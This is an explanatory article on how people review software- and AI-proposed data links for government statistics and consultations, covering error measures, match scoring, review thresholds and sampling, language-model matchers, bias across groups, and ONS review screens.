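# Human validation of AI-proposed data links in tools that inform policy

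## What automated linking proposes and what the reviewer confirms

In human validation of data links, a person confirms or rejects connections that software has suggested between pieces of data, before those connections enter a statistic, report or decision. Governments use it because much of their information sits in separate files or free text, in amounts too large for staff to compare by hand. The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, some of which draw more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025). Software compares the data instead and produces *proposed links*, which are suggested connections that nobody has yet confirmed. A *reviewer* then accepts or rejects them. Official statisticians call the reviewer's work *clerical review*.

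A proposed link may join two records, a text and a category, or two variables. The reviewer's task can look similar on screen in each case, but the criteria for a correct answer differ considerably.

### Three kinds of link

A record link is a claim that two records describe the same person, household or business. *Joined up data in government*, the Office for National Statistics' review of linkage methods across the UK government, gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Death registrations did not record ethnicity, so analysts linked them to the 2011 Census to study how the disease affected different ethnic groups. Each link was correct only if the person who died was the person on the census form. Because a link can be wrong, Doidge, Christen and Harron's *Quality assessment in data linkage* uses "match" for the true relationship between two records and "link" for the classification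 they are given.

Automated linking can propose a false link or miss a true one. The Australian guidance page *Linked Data Quality* describes twin sisters who live in the same house and share a surname and initials, so software may pair one twin's record with the other's. It also describes a Jane Smith who appears in another file as Jane Barnett because she changed her name after marriage, a link that software working from names alone will miss. Doidge and colleagues point out that people outperform an algorithm only when they have enough matching data or something extra, such as the original handwritten record. Where the identifying details are missing, neither the reviewer nor the software can tell whether two records belong to the same person.

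A theme link is a claim that a piece of text raises a given point. Consult, an AI tool built by the UK government's Incubator for AI, drafts a list of themes for each consultation question and then assigns themes to every response. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, gives the example of a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, where the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". If a respondent wrote that families buy what they can afford, careful readers would disagree about whether to file that under cheaper food, freedom of choice or both.

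Reviewers often disagree in this way. In an earlier, unpublished test that Makinson and colleagues cite, two reviewers chose exactly the same themes for only 62% of responses. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which covers a consultation on disability benefits, two people checked each of 17,000 responses and ended with identical themes for 65% of them, even though both had started from the same AI proposal. The Department for Transport writes in its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) that "ground truth is slippery." Some choices are still mistakes. For example, some of the reviewers whom Makinson and colleagues interviewed had marked a response "Other" because they forgot that a suitable theme was on the list. A theme link is therefore right if competent readers who know the theme's definition would accept it, and the only way to check that is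 to ask more readers.

An indicator link is a claim that two measured quantities move together. In *Synergies, Trade-offs, and Structural Pathways*, Kottari and Sahni (2026) took 79 yearly indicators of India's progress on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, mostly from 2000 to 2024, and correlated each with every other a year later. They kept the 2,643 links that were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Among these, better access to piped water preceded worse results on five health indicators, with four of the correlations close to −0.9. Kottari and Sahni suggest that piped water may do harm without control of water quality or sanitation.

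A reviewer who sees only the two series can confirm that their correlation is −0.9, but not that piped water damages health, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Kottari and Sahni link about 86% of the 3,081 possible pairs of their 79 indicators, with one link per pair because they keep only the stronger direction (exact ties aside). A likely explanation for so many links is that most of the series drifted steadily over the period, and two drifting series will correlate strongly whether or not one affects the other. The same network also ranks a closely related indicator, the share of people with at least basic drinking water services, among the ten with the most beneficial influence.

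*Uncovering SDG Interlinkages* (Fronza, Barbero Vignola and colleagues, 2023), a literature review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists the general problems: correlation does not establish cause or direction, other variables may drive both series, and one study found that swapping the dataset behind a variable changed the links considerably. The review also records many positive links between clean water and health, through pollution and disease. An indicator link is correct for a policymaker's purposes only if evidence from outside the pair supports it: a mechanism, a trial, or at least the same pattern in other data.

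### From source data to the policymaker's table

For record links, hospitals, registrars and government departments collect the source data. A linkage team cleans the names, dates and addresses, and its software gives each candidate pair a *match score*, which ranks pairs by how likely they are to be correct. The software accepts pairs with high scores and rejects pairs with low scores. Clerical reviewers decide on some or all of the pairs in between, called the *review band*. The linkage team then removes the names and passes the joined file to analysts, who compute rates and produce tables for policymakers.

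Linkers and analysts work separately to protect privacy, and Doidge and colleagues expect that to continue. The linkage team sees names but often not the medical or financial details. Analysts see those details and can spot impossibilities, such as patients in one set of linked hospital records who appeared to have been born twice or to have entered hospital after their deaths. But analysts cannot see the names to find out what went wrong, and most false links produce no such obvious errors.

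Theme links go through fewer steps. In the Scottish Government consultation on cosmetic procedures that Makinson and colleagues studied, Consult drafted the themes, four Scottish Government experts commented on them and an AI engineer made the changes. A large language model then assigned themes to responses. Six expert reviewers divided up the responses, read each one beside its proposed themes and corrected the tick boxes. The result is a count of responses per theme, and the evaluation calls the ranking of themes the key driver of policy recommendations. On one question, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 responses, but after the reviewers' corrections theme B led with 329 and A had 250. A reader could not tell from either set of counts which responses accounted for A's net loss of 68.

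The Department for Transport's tool assigns a theme to a response when most of several language models agree on it. Officials must review the list of themes, but checking individual links is optional because the department thinks staff time is more useful for getting the themes right and interpreting the results. A minister may therefore read percentages based on links that no one has checked individually, although the department reports these percentages as estimates with confidence intervals.

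For indicator links, the reviewing step may not exist. In the Indian study, a research centre compiled and rescaled the official figures, two mathematicians computed the correlations, and a significance test was used in place of a reviewer. Policy readers see the 2,643 links as a list of twelve priority indicators. The Joint Research Centre's online tool involves more human reading. Staff collected links from 92 publications, and users can open a description of each link. But the main display shows how many publications mention a link, which reflects how much attention the link has received as much as whether it is true. Fronza and colleagues suspect that the literature favours positive links.

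In all of these routes, the policymaker rarely sees a link. Consult's dashboard lets officials open the original responses, but someone reading a death rate by ethnic group or a ranked list of themes has to trust that the underlying links are sound.

### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical example, software proposes 100 links, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and misses another 20 true links. A reviewer checks all 100 proposals.

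| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right proposed links | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong proposed links | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The usual measures follow from this table and the 20 connections outside it.

- A *false link* is an accepted link that is wrong. There are 8.
- A *missed link* is a true connection that the system or the reviewer failed to accept. There are 24: the 4 that the reviewer threw out and the 20 that never came up.
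- *Precision* is the share of accepted links that are right: 76 out of 84, or 90%.
- *Recall* is the share of true connections that were accepted: 76 out of 100, or 76%.
- The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and runs from 0 to 1. Here it is 0.83.
- The *detection rate* is the share of wrong proposed links that the reviewer rejects: 12 out of 20, or 60%.
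- The *false rejection rate* is the share of right proposed links that the reviewer rejects: 4 out of 80, or 5%.

Precision, recall and F1 measure the final links, which reflect both the automated linking and the review. Only the detection rate and the false rejection rate isolate the reviewer's performance. Without review, precision and recall would both have been 80% and F1 would have been 0.80. The reviewer raised precision by ten percentage points and lowered recall by four.

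This reviewer could not add links, so recall could only fall. The same limit is normal in record linkage. Doidge and colleagues explain that true pairs with badly inconsistent data are hidden among a vast number of non-matching pairs and never reach a reviewer. They conclude that clerical review is better for estimating precision than recall. In consultation tools, by contrast, the reviewer has the whole response to read and can tick a theme that the software missed.

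The effect on precision has a simple form. If a share *p* of the proposed links is right, the reviewer's detection rate is *d* and the false rejection rate is *f*, then precision after review is

*p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)].

This exceeds *p* only when *d* is greater than *f*. A reviewer who approves everything has *d* = *f* = 0 and changes nothing. One who rejects links at random has *d* equal to *f*, on average, and so discards true links without improving precision. The effect of review also depends on the quality of the proposals. If 98 of 100 proposed links are right, the reviewer in the table, rejecting links at the same rates, will remove about one wrong link and about five right ones.

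Whether a missed link or a false link is worse depends on how the links will be used. Doidge and colleagues give the example of tracing people exposed to an infectious disease, where a missed link may leave someone unwarned and later inspection can remove false links. They contrast this with sending a letter about a sensitive health condition, where a false link is worse because the letter must not reach the wrong person.

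Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is of little help here. Two files of 10,000 records make 100 million possible pairs. If each person appears once per file, at most 10,000 of those pairs are matches, so a program that linked nothing would be at least 99.99% accurate. The same problem arises when a tool assigns themes to responses, because most themes are absent from most responses. The Department for Transport reports raw agreement above 92% between its tool and human analysts in a test where the F1 score was 0.75.

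Doidge and colleagues advise against using F1 to judge linkage quality, citing work by Hand and Christen which shows that it depends on how many links each method makes. In the Consult evaluations, F1 measures agreement with a single reviewer, because the reviewer's answer counts as the truth. If the tool assigns themes A and B and the reviewer settles on A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is two thirds and the response scores 0.8. The evaluators average these scores over all responses with at least one theme.

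### How much a person's approval adds

Whether the reviewer has seen the tool's proposal makes a great difference. In *blind review*, the reviewer judges the case without seeing the proposal. In *open review*, the reviewer sees the proposal and accepts or changes it. Open review is faster, but it allows *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

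The Department for Transport tested its consultation tool against themes that people had assigned independently, and the tool's F1 score was 0.75. On live consultations, where social researchers saw the tool's assignments and changed those they disagreed with, the score was 0.93.

The gap between 0.75 in the blind test and 0.93 in the open one doesn't show that the tool performed better on live work. The two tests used different consultation questions, only seven of them in the live test of assignments, and some may have been easier. Blind reviewers also make mistakes, and each one counts against the tool, so 0.75 probably understates its quality. In an open test, reviewers may reasonably accept a theme that they would not have picked themselves. Some may also have approved assignments that they would have called wrong if they had not seen the tool's answer first, and a reviewer who clicked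 "save" on every response without reading it would have produced a score of 1.0. The score of 0.93 is compatible with any mixture of these explanations.

A high approval rate can come from accurate software or from inattentive review, and the approved links look the same in either case. Anyone who relies on those links needs to know how much the reviewer's approval adds to the system's own accuracy. That depends on how often the reviewer catches wrong links and how often they reject correct ones, and neither rate can be worked out from approvals alone.

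## Deciding which proposed links a person must check

Few teams can check every proposed link, and most links don't need checking. A linkage team needs a score to identify the pairs a person should review. For record links, the score usually comes from a method that the Canadian statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. According to *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026), a simulation of Germany's planned register-based census, their method still generally performs best in comparisons. Germany's statistics office runs a version of it in Splink, a free linkage program.

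### From agreeing fields to a probability

The software compares two records field by field and needs two probabilities for each field. The *m-probability* is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move house, change their names and make spelling mistakes. The *u-probability* is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. It is about one half for sex, so agreement on sex is weak evidence of a match, but it is tiny for a full date of birth.

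Agreement on a field adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the pair's match score, and disagreement adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. If *m* is 0.95 and *u* is 0.01, agreement is 95 times as likely for a true match as for a non-match, so it adds 6.6, while disagreement subtracts 4.3. The match score, also called the total weight, is the sum over all fields.

To turn the weight into a probability, the software also needs the prior odds, which are the odds that a pair is a match before any comparison. Two files that list the same 10,000 people contain 10,000 true pairs among 100 million possible pairs, so the prior odds are about 1 to 10,000. Each point of weight doubles the odds. A weight of 15 multiplies them by 2¹⁵, or 32,768, which gives odds of about 3.3 to 1 and a probability of 77%.

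With four fields that all have these values of *m* and *u*, and the same prior odds, the possible results are far apart:

| Comparison of the two records | Total weight | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| All four fields agree | 26.3 | 99.99% |
| Three agree, one disagrees | 15.4 | 81% |
| Two agree, two disagree | 4.5 | 0.2% |

Only the pairs in the middle row need a person.

Nobody knows at the start which pairs are true matches, so the software must estimate *m* and *u* from unlabelled data. It usually does this by expectation-maximisation, which starts with rough values, computes each pair's match probability, re-estimates *m* and *u* from those probabilities, and repeats until the numbers settle. Most programs also allow partial agreement between names, which sometimes gives odd results. Dasanaike (2026) points out in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social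 Science Research* that "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97 out of 1 on a common measure of string similarity, while "Robert" and "Bob" score only 0.50.

Adding up the weights assumes that the fields are independent once it is known whether the two records belong to the same person. Twins break this assumption because they share a surname, an address and a date of birth for a single reason, but the software counts these as three separate pieces of evidence. Doidge and colleagues explain that such violations do little harm to the ranking of pairs but distort the probabilities more. A team can therefore rank its pairs reliably and still badly misjudge how many of them are true.

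### Setting the two thresholds

The review band lies between an upper and a lower score threshold. In *Sampling-Based Clerical Review Methods in Probabilistic Linking* (2011), the Australian Bureau of Statistics proposes using samples to set both. The team draws pairs from each range of scores, and reviewers classify them. The team then sets the upper threshold where the share of wrong links above it is tolerable, and the lower one where true matches are too rare to justify searching for them.

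Data from Lam, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, show why the team should not simply use the software's own probabilities. They ran Splink on 50,000 person records, looking for duplicates, in a practice dataset that includes each person's true identity. Splink scored 478,307 candidate pairs, which Lam and colleagues divided into ten bands by score. These are the top seven:

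| Score band | Pairs | Splink's average probability | Pairs that were true matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51,605 | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 47,801 | 0% | 27.0% |
| 6 | 53,107 | 2% | 71.4% |
| 7 | 52,566 | 15% | 72.5% |
| 8 | 46,281 | 71% | 89.2% |
| 9 | 45,819 | 98% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 45,182 | 100% | 99.99% |

Each band contained a larger share of true matches than the band below it, so the ranking was reliable, but the probabilities were inaccurate. In band 6, Splink gave the average pair a 2% chance of being a match, but 71% of the pairs were matches. A team that rejected every pair with a stated probability below 50% would have lost nearly all of the roughly 76,000 true matches in bands 6 and 7.

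The same figures show the effect of moving each threshold. If the software accepts only band 10 automatically, it lets in about five false links. Lowering the upper threshold to include band 9 saves 45,819 reviews and adds about 840 false links. Including band 8 would add another 5,000 false links. Near the lower threshold, reviewers who read all of band 5 could recover about 12,900 true matches. In band 4, they would have to read eight pairs to find each true match. If the team raises the lower threshold to save that work, it loses those matches without anyone noticing.

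Where to set the cutoff depends on how the data will be used. According to *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, German official statisticians usually design their linkage to minimise false links. This requires a high threshold for accepting a link, so more true links are missed.

### An invented example: 100,000 proposed links

Suppose a program proposes 100,000 links. Of these, 90,000 score above the upper threshold, and 180 of them are wrong. The other 10,000 fall in the review band, and 2,000 of them are wrong.

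| What the team does with the band | Links accepted | Wrong links accepted | Share wrong | Right links lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all of it | 100,000 | 2,180 | 2.18% | 0 |
| Rejects all of it | 90,000 | 180 | 0.20% | 8,000 |
| Reviews it without mistakes | 98,000 | 180 | 0.18% | 0 |
| Reviews it with a 60% detection rate and a 5% false rejection rate | 98,400 | 980 | 1.00% | 400 |

Without review, the team must either accept the whole band, which adds 2,000 false links, or reject it, which loses 8,000 correct ones. Rejecting it makes sense only if a false link does at least four times as much damage as a lost correct one. That may be true for a letter about a diagnosis, but it is unlikely for a count of hospital admissions, where losing 8% of the correct links could distort the result more than the false links would.

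A reviewer who catches 60% of wrong links and rejects 5% of right ones removes 1,200 wrong links and 400 right ones. If the same person also checked the 90,000 high-scoring links at the same rates, they would remove another 108 wrong links and about 4,490 right ones. An upper threshold therefore saves money and can also protect the data, because even a fairly careful reviewer can make the data worse by checking links above it.

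The table leaves out the true matches that scored below the lower threshold, because the program never proposed them.

### Spending a limited review budget

Suppose the team can review only 2,000 of the 10,000 links in the band. It could aim to correct as many wrong links as possible or to find out how many there are, but the best selection of links for one goal is poor for the other.

A random 2,000 would contain about 400 wrong links. If the reviewers find them all and the team accepts the rest of the band, the share of accepted links that are wrong falls only from 2.18% to 1.79%. But the sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate in the 8,000 links that nobody read. The Australian Bureau of Statistics also proposes *acceptance sampling*, a technique from factory inspection. Inspectors check a sample from each batch and pass the batch if the sample contains few enough faults. They closely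 inspect only the batches that fail.

Alternatively, the team can pick the hardest pairs, usually those closest to the threshold. If half of the hardest 2,000 are wrong, reviewers who make no mistakes remove 1,000 wrong links, and the share of accepted links that are wrong falls to 1.19%. But the sample no longer represents the band, so anyone who took its 50% error rate as typical would expect 4,000 wrong links among the remaining 8,000, when there are 1,000.

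*Active learning* extends this approach. Reviewers label some difficult pairs, and the software retrains on their answers and selects new difficult pairs, repeating this cycle until the budget runs out. Doidge and colleagues report experiments in which a few hundred labelled examples gave results comparable to those of classifiers with full training data. Such results often depend on the assumption that reviewers make no mistakes. *ALER* (2026), a system of this kind, limits the number of questions to the reviewer and assumes that every answer is right. *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure* (2024) notes that many studies make this assumption, and rejects it for its own setting, where privacy rules restrict what the reviewer can see. Reviewers are also most likely to err on the hardest pairs, and in active learning a mistake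 affects more than one link because the software applies it to similar pairs.

### Sampling the most ambiguous records

Scores for individual pairs can hide ambiguity between candidates. A hospital record may match the census entries of two twins equally well, so both pairs score highly even though at most one can be right. To measure this ambiguity, Lam and colleagues calculate two numbers for each record. *Matchability* is the model's probability that the record has a true match among its candidates. *Conditional perplexity* is the effective number of plausible candidates, assuming that there is a match. It equals exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is each candidate's share of the probability. Two equally likely candidates give a perplexity of 2, while two candidates at 90% and 10% give about 1.4.

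Lam and colleagues' design sorts candidate pairs into small groups by score band, ambiguity, pattern of agreeing fields, and gender, and draws a random sample from each group. It sets tighter margins of error for the high score bands (3 percentage points in the top two, against 7 in the bottom two) and for more ambiguous records. The baseline version required review of 109,479 pairs (22.9% of the total). The budget version loosened every margin by the same factor and required review of 34,263 pairs (7.2%). The study used the known answers in place of human reviewers' decisions, so every simulated decision was correct.

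The published abstract of *Designing An Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review Strategy* (2026) gives 4.2% for the baseline and 9.3% for the budget design, which a reader could mistake for the share of wrong links. According to the full paper, each figure is the average gap, over five simulated samples, between the estimated and the true share of candidate pairs that were matches. The true share was about 48%, judging by the band figures, and the budget design's estimate missed it by about nine percentage points on average.

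The budget design also overestimated the share of matches in nearly every band. In the lowest band, only 0.17% of pairs were matches and the estimate was off by 3.5 points, so it must have been too high, because a share can't be below zero. The errors in the separate bands add up to the overall error only if nearly all of them were overestimates, so the design must have put the overall share of matches at about 57%. Chance in the sampling is not a plausible explanation, because the five samples were off by nearly the same amount, 9.32 points on average and 9.36 at worst. Under the paper's assumptions the estimates should be unbiased, so something in the allocation or the weighting probably pushed them up.

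This matters when setting thresholds. In band 5, where 27% of pairs were matches, the budget estimate would have been about 50%, so a team relying on it would have expected to find nearly twice as many matches as the band contained. In the top three bands, the estimates were within about 1.2 percentage points of the true match rate, which is accurate enough for deciding which links to accept automatically.

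The study compares its design only with the same design using a larger sample, not with plain random sampling, so it doesn't establish that targeting ambiguous records beats a simpler method. Cutting the workload by two thirds increased the errors and also moved the gender mix of the sample further from that of the candidate pairs, by an extra 4 to 11 points depending on the band.

### Language models as matchers

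Better software might leave fewer pairs for people to check, but language models added almost nothing when Dasanaike compared matchers on ordinary records of people. The task was to link North Carolina voters who had changed address to a file of one million voters, using names and birth years. Splink and fastLink, another program based on Fellegi and Sunter's method, reached F1 scores of 97.4 and 96.7 out of 100. EnsembleLink, Dasanaike's own combination of small language models and string comparison, reached 97.5, and Fuzzylink, which had GPT-5.2 label some of the pairs, reached 97.1.

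The differences were larger when Dasanaike removed the true match for a fifth of the voters. Fuzzylink gave a false link to 1.0% of the people left without a true match, fastLink to 1.8%, EnsembleLink to 6.5% and Splink to 8.8%. Part of the difference comes from where each program's cut-off fell, since Dasanaike chose most of the cut-offs to maximise F1. Still, these rates matter a good deal when a government links a population to a register of deaths, because most people should have no match.

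Language models did much better on names in different scripts. When Dasanaike linked names in six languages to their English forms, EnsembleLink scored 75.9, while Splink and fastLink scored below 6. This could help a government that receives names in Arabic or Chinese script, although the test used names of people, places and organisations from the public database Wikidata rather than government records.

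Restrictions on sharing data are a bigger obstacle than money or computing time. Fuzzylink sends the text of candidate pairs to a commercial provider, which many agreements on government data would forbid. The other three programs run on the user's own machine. Fuzzylink's calls to GPT-5.2 cost about $2 for the voter tests and $245 for the whole study. EnsembleLink matched 1,000 voters against a million in about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

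In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 1,215 matchers on records of products, publications, books, films and software, varying model size and design separately. Larger models did not consistently perform better. Generative matchers, which write out an answer such as "yes" or "no", had no general advantage over models that read both records together and return a score, though they performed better when the new data differed from the training data. A bare "yes" is less useful for a review band, however, because the team can't use it to rank links. The team can derive a score from the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no", but that score still needs testing.

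Such scores can set a threshold only if they are well *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the links given 80% confidence are right. A common measure of calibration is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For each voter's best candidate link, Dasanaike found a gap of 0.01 for Splink, 0.02 for fastLink and 0.07 for fuzzylink. On names across scripts, fuzzylink's gap rose to 0.25, and its confidence scores were usually too low. EnsembleLink's score ranks links but is not a probability. After Dasanaike adjusted the scores using a small labelled sample, every gap fell to 0.01 or less.

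Splink was well calibrated in Dasanaike's test, but in the data used by Lam and colleagues, it gave an average match probability of 2% to pairs of which 71% were true matches. The two tests used different records and settings, and Dasanaike looked only at the best candidate for each person, where most cases are easy. Good calibration on one dataset evidently doesn't guarantee it on another.

A small average gap between confidence and accuracy can also hide larger gaps in the range of scores that matters for review. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to match products, citations, songs and companies. Its average gaps were modest, from 0.004 to 0.055. But nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1, even on datasets where it made many mistakes, so checking only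 the links scored near 50% would catch few of the wrong ones. On the product data, the largest gap in any range of scores averaged 0.93, though that figure is unstable because few pairs fell in the middle ranges. *Temperature scaling*, which spreads the scores out without changing their order, reduced the average gap by up to 24%.

The available evidence supports ranking pairs by a language model's score and setting the thresholds with a labelled sample from the team's own data. The model's stated confidence cannot replace that sample.

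### Whose records fall into the band

Pairs fall in the review band when some details agree and others are missing, out of date or shared with someone else. This happens to some people more often than others. Doidge and colleagues list age, gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic status among the characteristics commonly associated with linkage errors.

Missing identifiers are one cause of linkage errors. In a study of infections among children in intensive care, only 51% of the laboratory records included an NHS number, the unique patient identifier in England. Without it, linkage depends on details such as postcode, date of birth and sex. Someone who has moved will have different postcodes in old and new records, and twins may match on all three details. In English hospital data, researchers found that false links were associated with preterm birth and ethnic group.

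In a simulation, Dasanaike found that Splink and fastLink handled nicknames, dropped middle names and light spelling errors well, but failed when first and last names were swapped or when one file held the whole name in a single field with the surname first. These failures are presumably more likely for people from countries where the surname normally comes first, and for people whose names officials have transcribed from another script.

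Unlinked records can come disproportionately from unexpected groups. In an Australian study that linked mothers' hospital records to their babies', 99% of records linked. Stillbirths, preterm births, births in private hospitals and Australian-born mothers were over-represented among the rest. A team has to examine its own unlinked records to know which groups it is missing.

Reviewers never see the records of some people with the poorest data. In the four-field example above, if a person has moved house but has complete records, those records agree on three fields and disagree on one. This gives an 81% probability and puts the pair in the review band. If another person has moved and is missing one of the other fields, the missing field normally adds nothing to the score. That pair has two agreements and one disagreement, so the probability drops to about 4% and the software may well reject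 the link automatically.

Rejecting the whole band can therefore remove a much larger share of one group's right links than the average suggests. In the invented example, suppose a minority accounts for 10% of all the right links but 30% of the right links in the band. If the team rejects the band, the minority loses about 25% of its right links and everyone else loses about 6%. The overall figure of 8% would not show this difference, and a small random sample might also miss it if it included few members of the minority. For audits of this kind, Lam and colleagues recommend a minimum sample for each important subgroup, with extra sampling of minority groups.

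## Showing a proposed link to a reviewer

A reviewer can judge a proposed link only from what the screen displays. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) built several screens for this work when it prepared to link the 2021 Census to the Census Coverage Survey, a smaller survey that helps it estimate how many people the census missed. Shipsey and Edwards (2021), in *Quality Control and Quality Assurance Strategy for 2021 Census*, include an example of a pair that needs a person:

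| | Name | Date of birth | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Catherine Elizabeth Williams | 10/09/1972 | Flat A, 16 Grove Road, PO15 4NW |
| Survey | Katy Vvillaivis | 09/10/1972 | 16 Grove Road, Ground Floor Apartment, PO15 4NW |

A person can see that a scanner has probably misread "Williams", that Katy is short for Catherine, that someone may have swapped the day and the month, and that Flat A could well be on the ground floor. An automatic rule loose enough to accept this pair would also accept too many false links.

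### Pairs, clusters and candidate lists

When two records are shown side by side, a reviewer can easily compare each field but can't see whether a third record would fit better. The ONS system shows the whole cluster on one screen when a record matches more than one other. This helps with twins at one address, or a father and son who share a name, but clusters take longer to review. Lam and colleagues note that reviewers quickly settle a record with one clear match but take much longer when there are several plausible candidates.

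An ONS reviewer can select up to four records from the pair screen and open "more information", which gives details such as other addresses, marital status and ethnicity. The reviewer can also open a household view, which lists everyone else at each address. If the same relatives appear in both households, the link is more likely to be right. The household view also lets the reviewer pair off siblings one by one.

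Reviewers link whole households on a separate two-page screen. The first page shows the people the ONS has already linked, and the second shows those still unlinked. Reviewers could easily treat the earlier links as settled, although some may be wrong. They can break these links, and the most recent reviewer decision stands.

Reviewers see each survey record that is still unlinked alongside a candidate list of up to 15 census records. In 2011, staff searched the census by hand for matches to such records. The list is faster, but a reviewer who finds no match on it declares the survey record unmatchable, even though the right census record might have ranked sixteenth.

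From its rehearsals, the ONS expected very different results from the three routes:

| Route | Expected links | Expected false links | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair or cluster | 40,513 | 162 | 0.4% |
| Household | 33,148 | 66 | 0.2% |
| Candidate list | 2,048 | 205 | 10% |

These figures don't show that lists cause mistakes, because the list stage comes last and gets the poorest records. The ONS also expected only about 2,000 of the roughly 65,000 survey records at that stage to have a true match, so the right answer for about 31 in every 32 lists is "none of these". If nearly all 205 false links came from those lists, reviewers wrongly picked a candidate from about one in 300 of them. Even that low rate would make a tenth of the accepted links false, because there are so few true matches.

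### Usability faults in the July 2020 test

In July 2020, ONS researchers watched five reviewers use the system remotely for a full day and then interviewed them. They found several faults with the highlighting, which marks differences between records. It sometimes hid middle names on the candidate list, so reviewers had to turn it off to compare full names. It also marked whole addresses as different because the survey addresses contained commas and the census addresses did not. When reviewers scrolled down a long list, the highlighting and sorting controls disappeared.

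Reviewers working through candidate lists often forgot which records they had checked and opened the same ones again. They asked for a way to remove a candidate or grey it out. Names sometimes failed to load on the main screen, so reviewers had to open "more information" to read them. They had to go back through the main screen each time they wanted to move from "more information" to the household view.

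The household screen caused a more serious misunderstanding. Its "same person" button meant that two records belonged to one person, but some reviewers thought it also added the person to the household. They tried to add siblings who were not matches for each other, then had to undo the links and send the case to an expert.

The researchers did not yet have accuracy data, so they could connect these faults with frustration and lost time but could not count any resulting wrong links. Some faults could plausibly cause errors. A middle name may be the only visible difference between a father and son, and a highlighted comma could make a true match look doubtful. Still, reviewers found the highlighting helpful on candidate lists and kept it on. The ONS researchers recommended fixing it and keeping it visible during scrolling.

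A survey of people who work with data gives some support to the worry about commas. In *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026) asked 51 participants, mostly in technical jobs, to flag anything incorrect or suspicious in a small table of records. Two of the records were valid but oddly formatted. One had "BACHELORS" in capitals, and the other had an income of "61000" without a dollar sign or comma. At least one of the two was flagged by 29 participants. AbdElazim and colleagues attribute this to the formatting, but no group saw the same records in standard formatting, so some participants may have objected to something else, such as the income itself.

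### Which fields the reviewer sees

Dharmawimala, Christen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity of record pairs and mental models in clerical review*, tested whether reviewers do better with a varied set of pairs. They drew samples of difficult pairs from a large public population database, each with 100 true matches and 100 non-matches. The samples differed in how many distinct patterns of similarity they contained and in which identifying fields, such as names and addresses, the reviewers could see. All six authors judged every sample blind.

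The choice of fields mattered more for informed decisions than the variety of pairs. The reviewers also seemed to rely on a mental picture of what a match or a non-match looks like. The published abstract gives no error rates, so the size of either effect is unknown. The six reviewers were linkage researchers, who may review differently from temporary census staff. Half the pairs in their samples were matches, whereas true matches were rare on the ONS candidate lists.

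A mental picture can mislead a reviewer when a record is unusual. In the survey by AbdElazim and colleagues, 31 of the 51 participants flagged at least one record that was valid but unusual. This task's records included a software engineer earning $112,000 in Nunavut, in Canada's far north. Another task showed two people of Chinese ethnicity named "Li Wei" and "Wei Li", one an HR manager on $72,000 and the other a "people operations lead" on $71,000. They were meant to be different people, but 24 participants (47%) judged them to be the same person. Those participants were about as confident as the ones who kept the records apart.

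AbdElazim and colleagues regard the pair as clearly non-matching, which is debatable. The two job titles can describe the same work, the incomes are close, and Chinese names often appear in both orders because the surname traditionally comes first. One of the ONS's automatic rules accepts records with the forename and surname swapped, but only if the date of birth, sex and postcode agree. The survey pair, as AbdElazim and colleagues describe it, included neither a date of birth nor an address. Many of the 24 may have made a reasonable guess from poor evidence, but they were wrong to be confident about it. A single pair also can't show how often reviewers merge Chinese names.

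Both studies suggest that a team should decide which fields to display before choosing the layout. If the screen has no field that could distinguish two people with similar names, the reviewer needs a way to answer "cannot tell". Every ONS matching screen lets reviewers send a case to an expert.

### Showing the score or a reason

Reviewers could also see the match score, but a single number can hide the differences that matter. *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure* illustrates this with two made-up pairs that both score 0.82:

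| | First name | Surname | Date of birth | City | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Paula / Paul | Smith / Smith | 7 Sept 1976 / 7 June 1974 | Raleigh / Raleigh | Different people |
| Pair 2 | Peter / Peter | Cohen / Cohen | 7 Sept 1976 / 7 Sept 1976 | Leland / Raleigh | Same person |

Pair 1 has two moderate differences, while Pair 2 has one large difference that a house move would explain. A reviewer can tell the pairs apart by looking at the fields, but not from the score.

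A score can also be badly wrong. A reviewer who saw "2%" next to one of the pairs that Splink underrated in the test by Lam and colleagues would have a strong reason to reject it, but rejecting it would usually be a mistake.

How far people follow such hints is less clear. In a study by AbdElazim and colleagues, participants flagged suspicious records and then saw which ones an expert had flagged. Of the 46 who changed at least one answer, 31 moved towards the expert. Participants were more sceptical of a machine. In a missing-data task, they chose the likely education level of a 35-year-old teacher and then saw a model's recommendation of "high school". Only five of the 51 participants switched to it.

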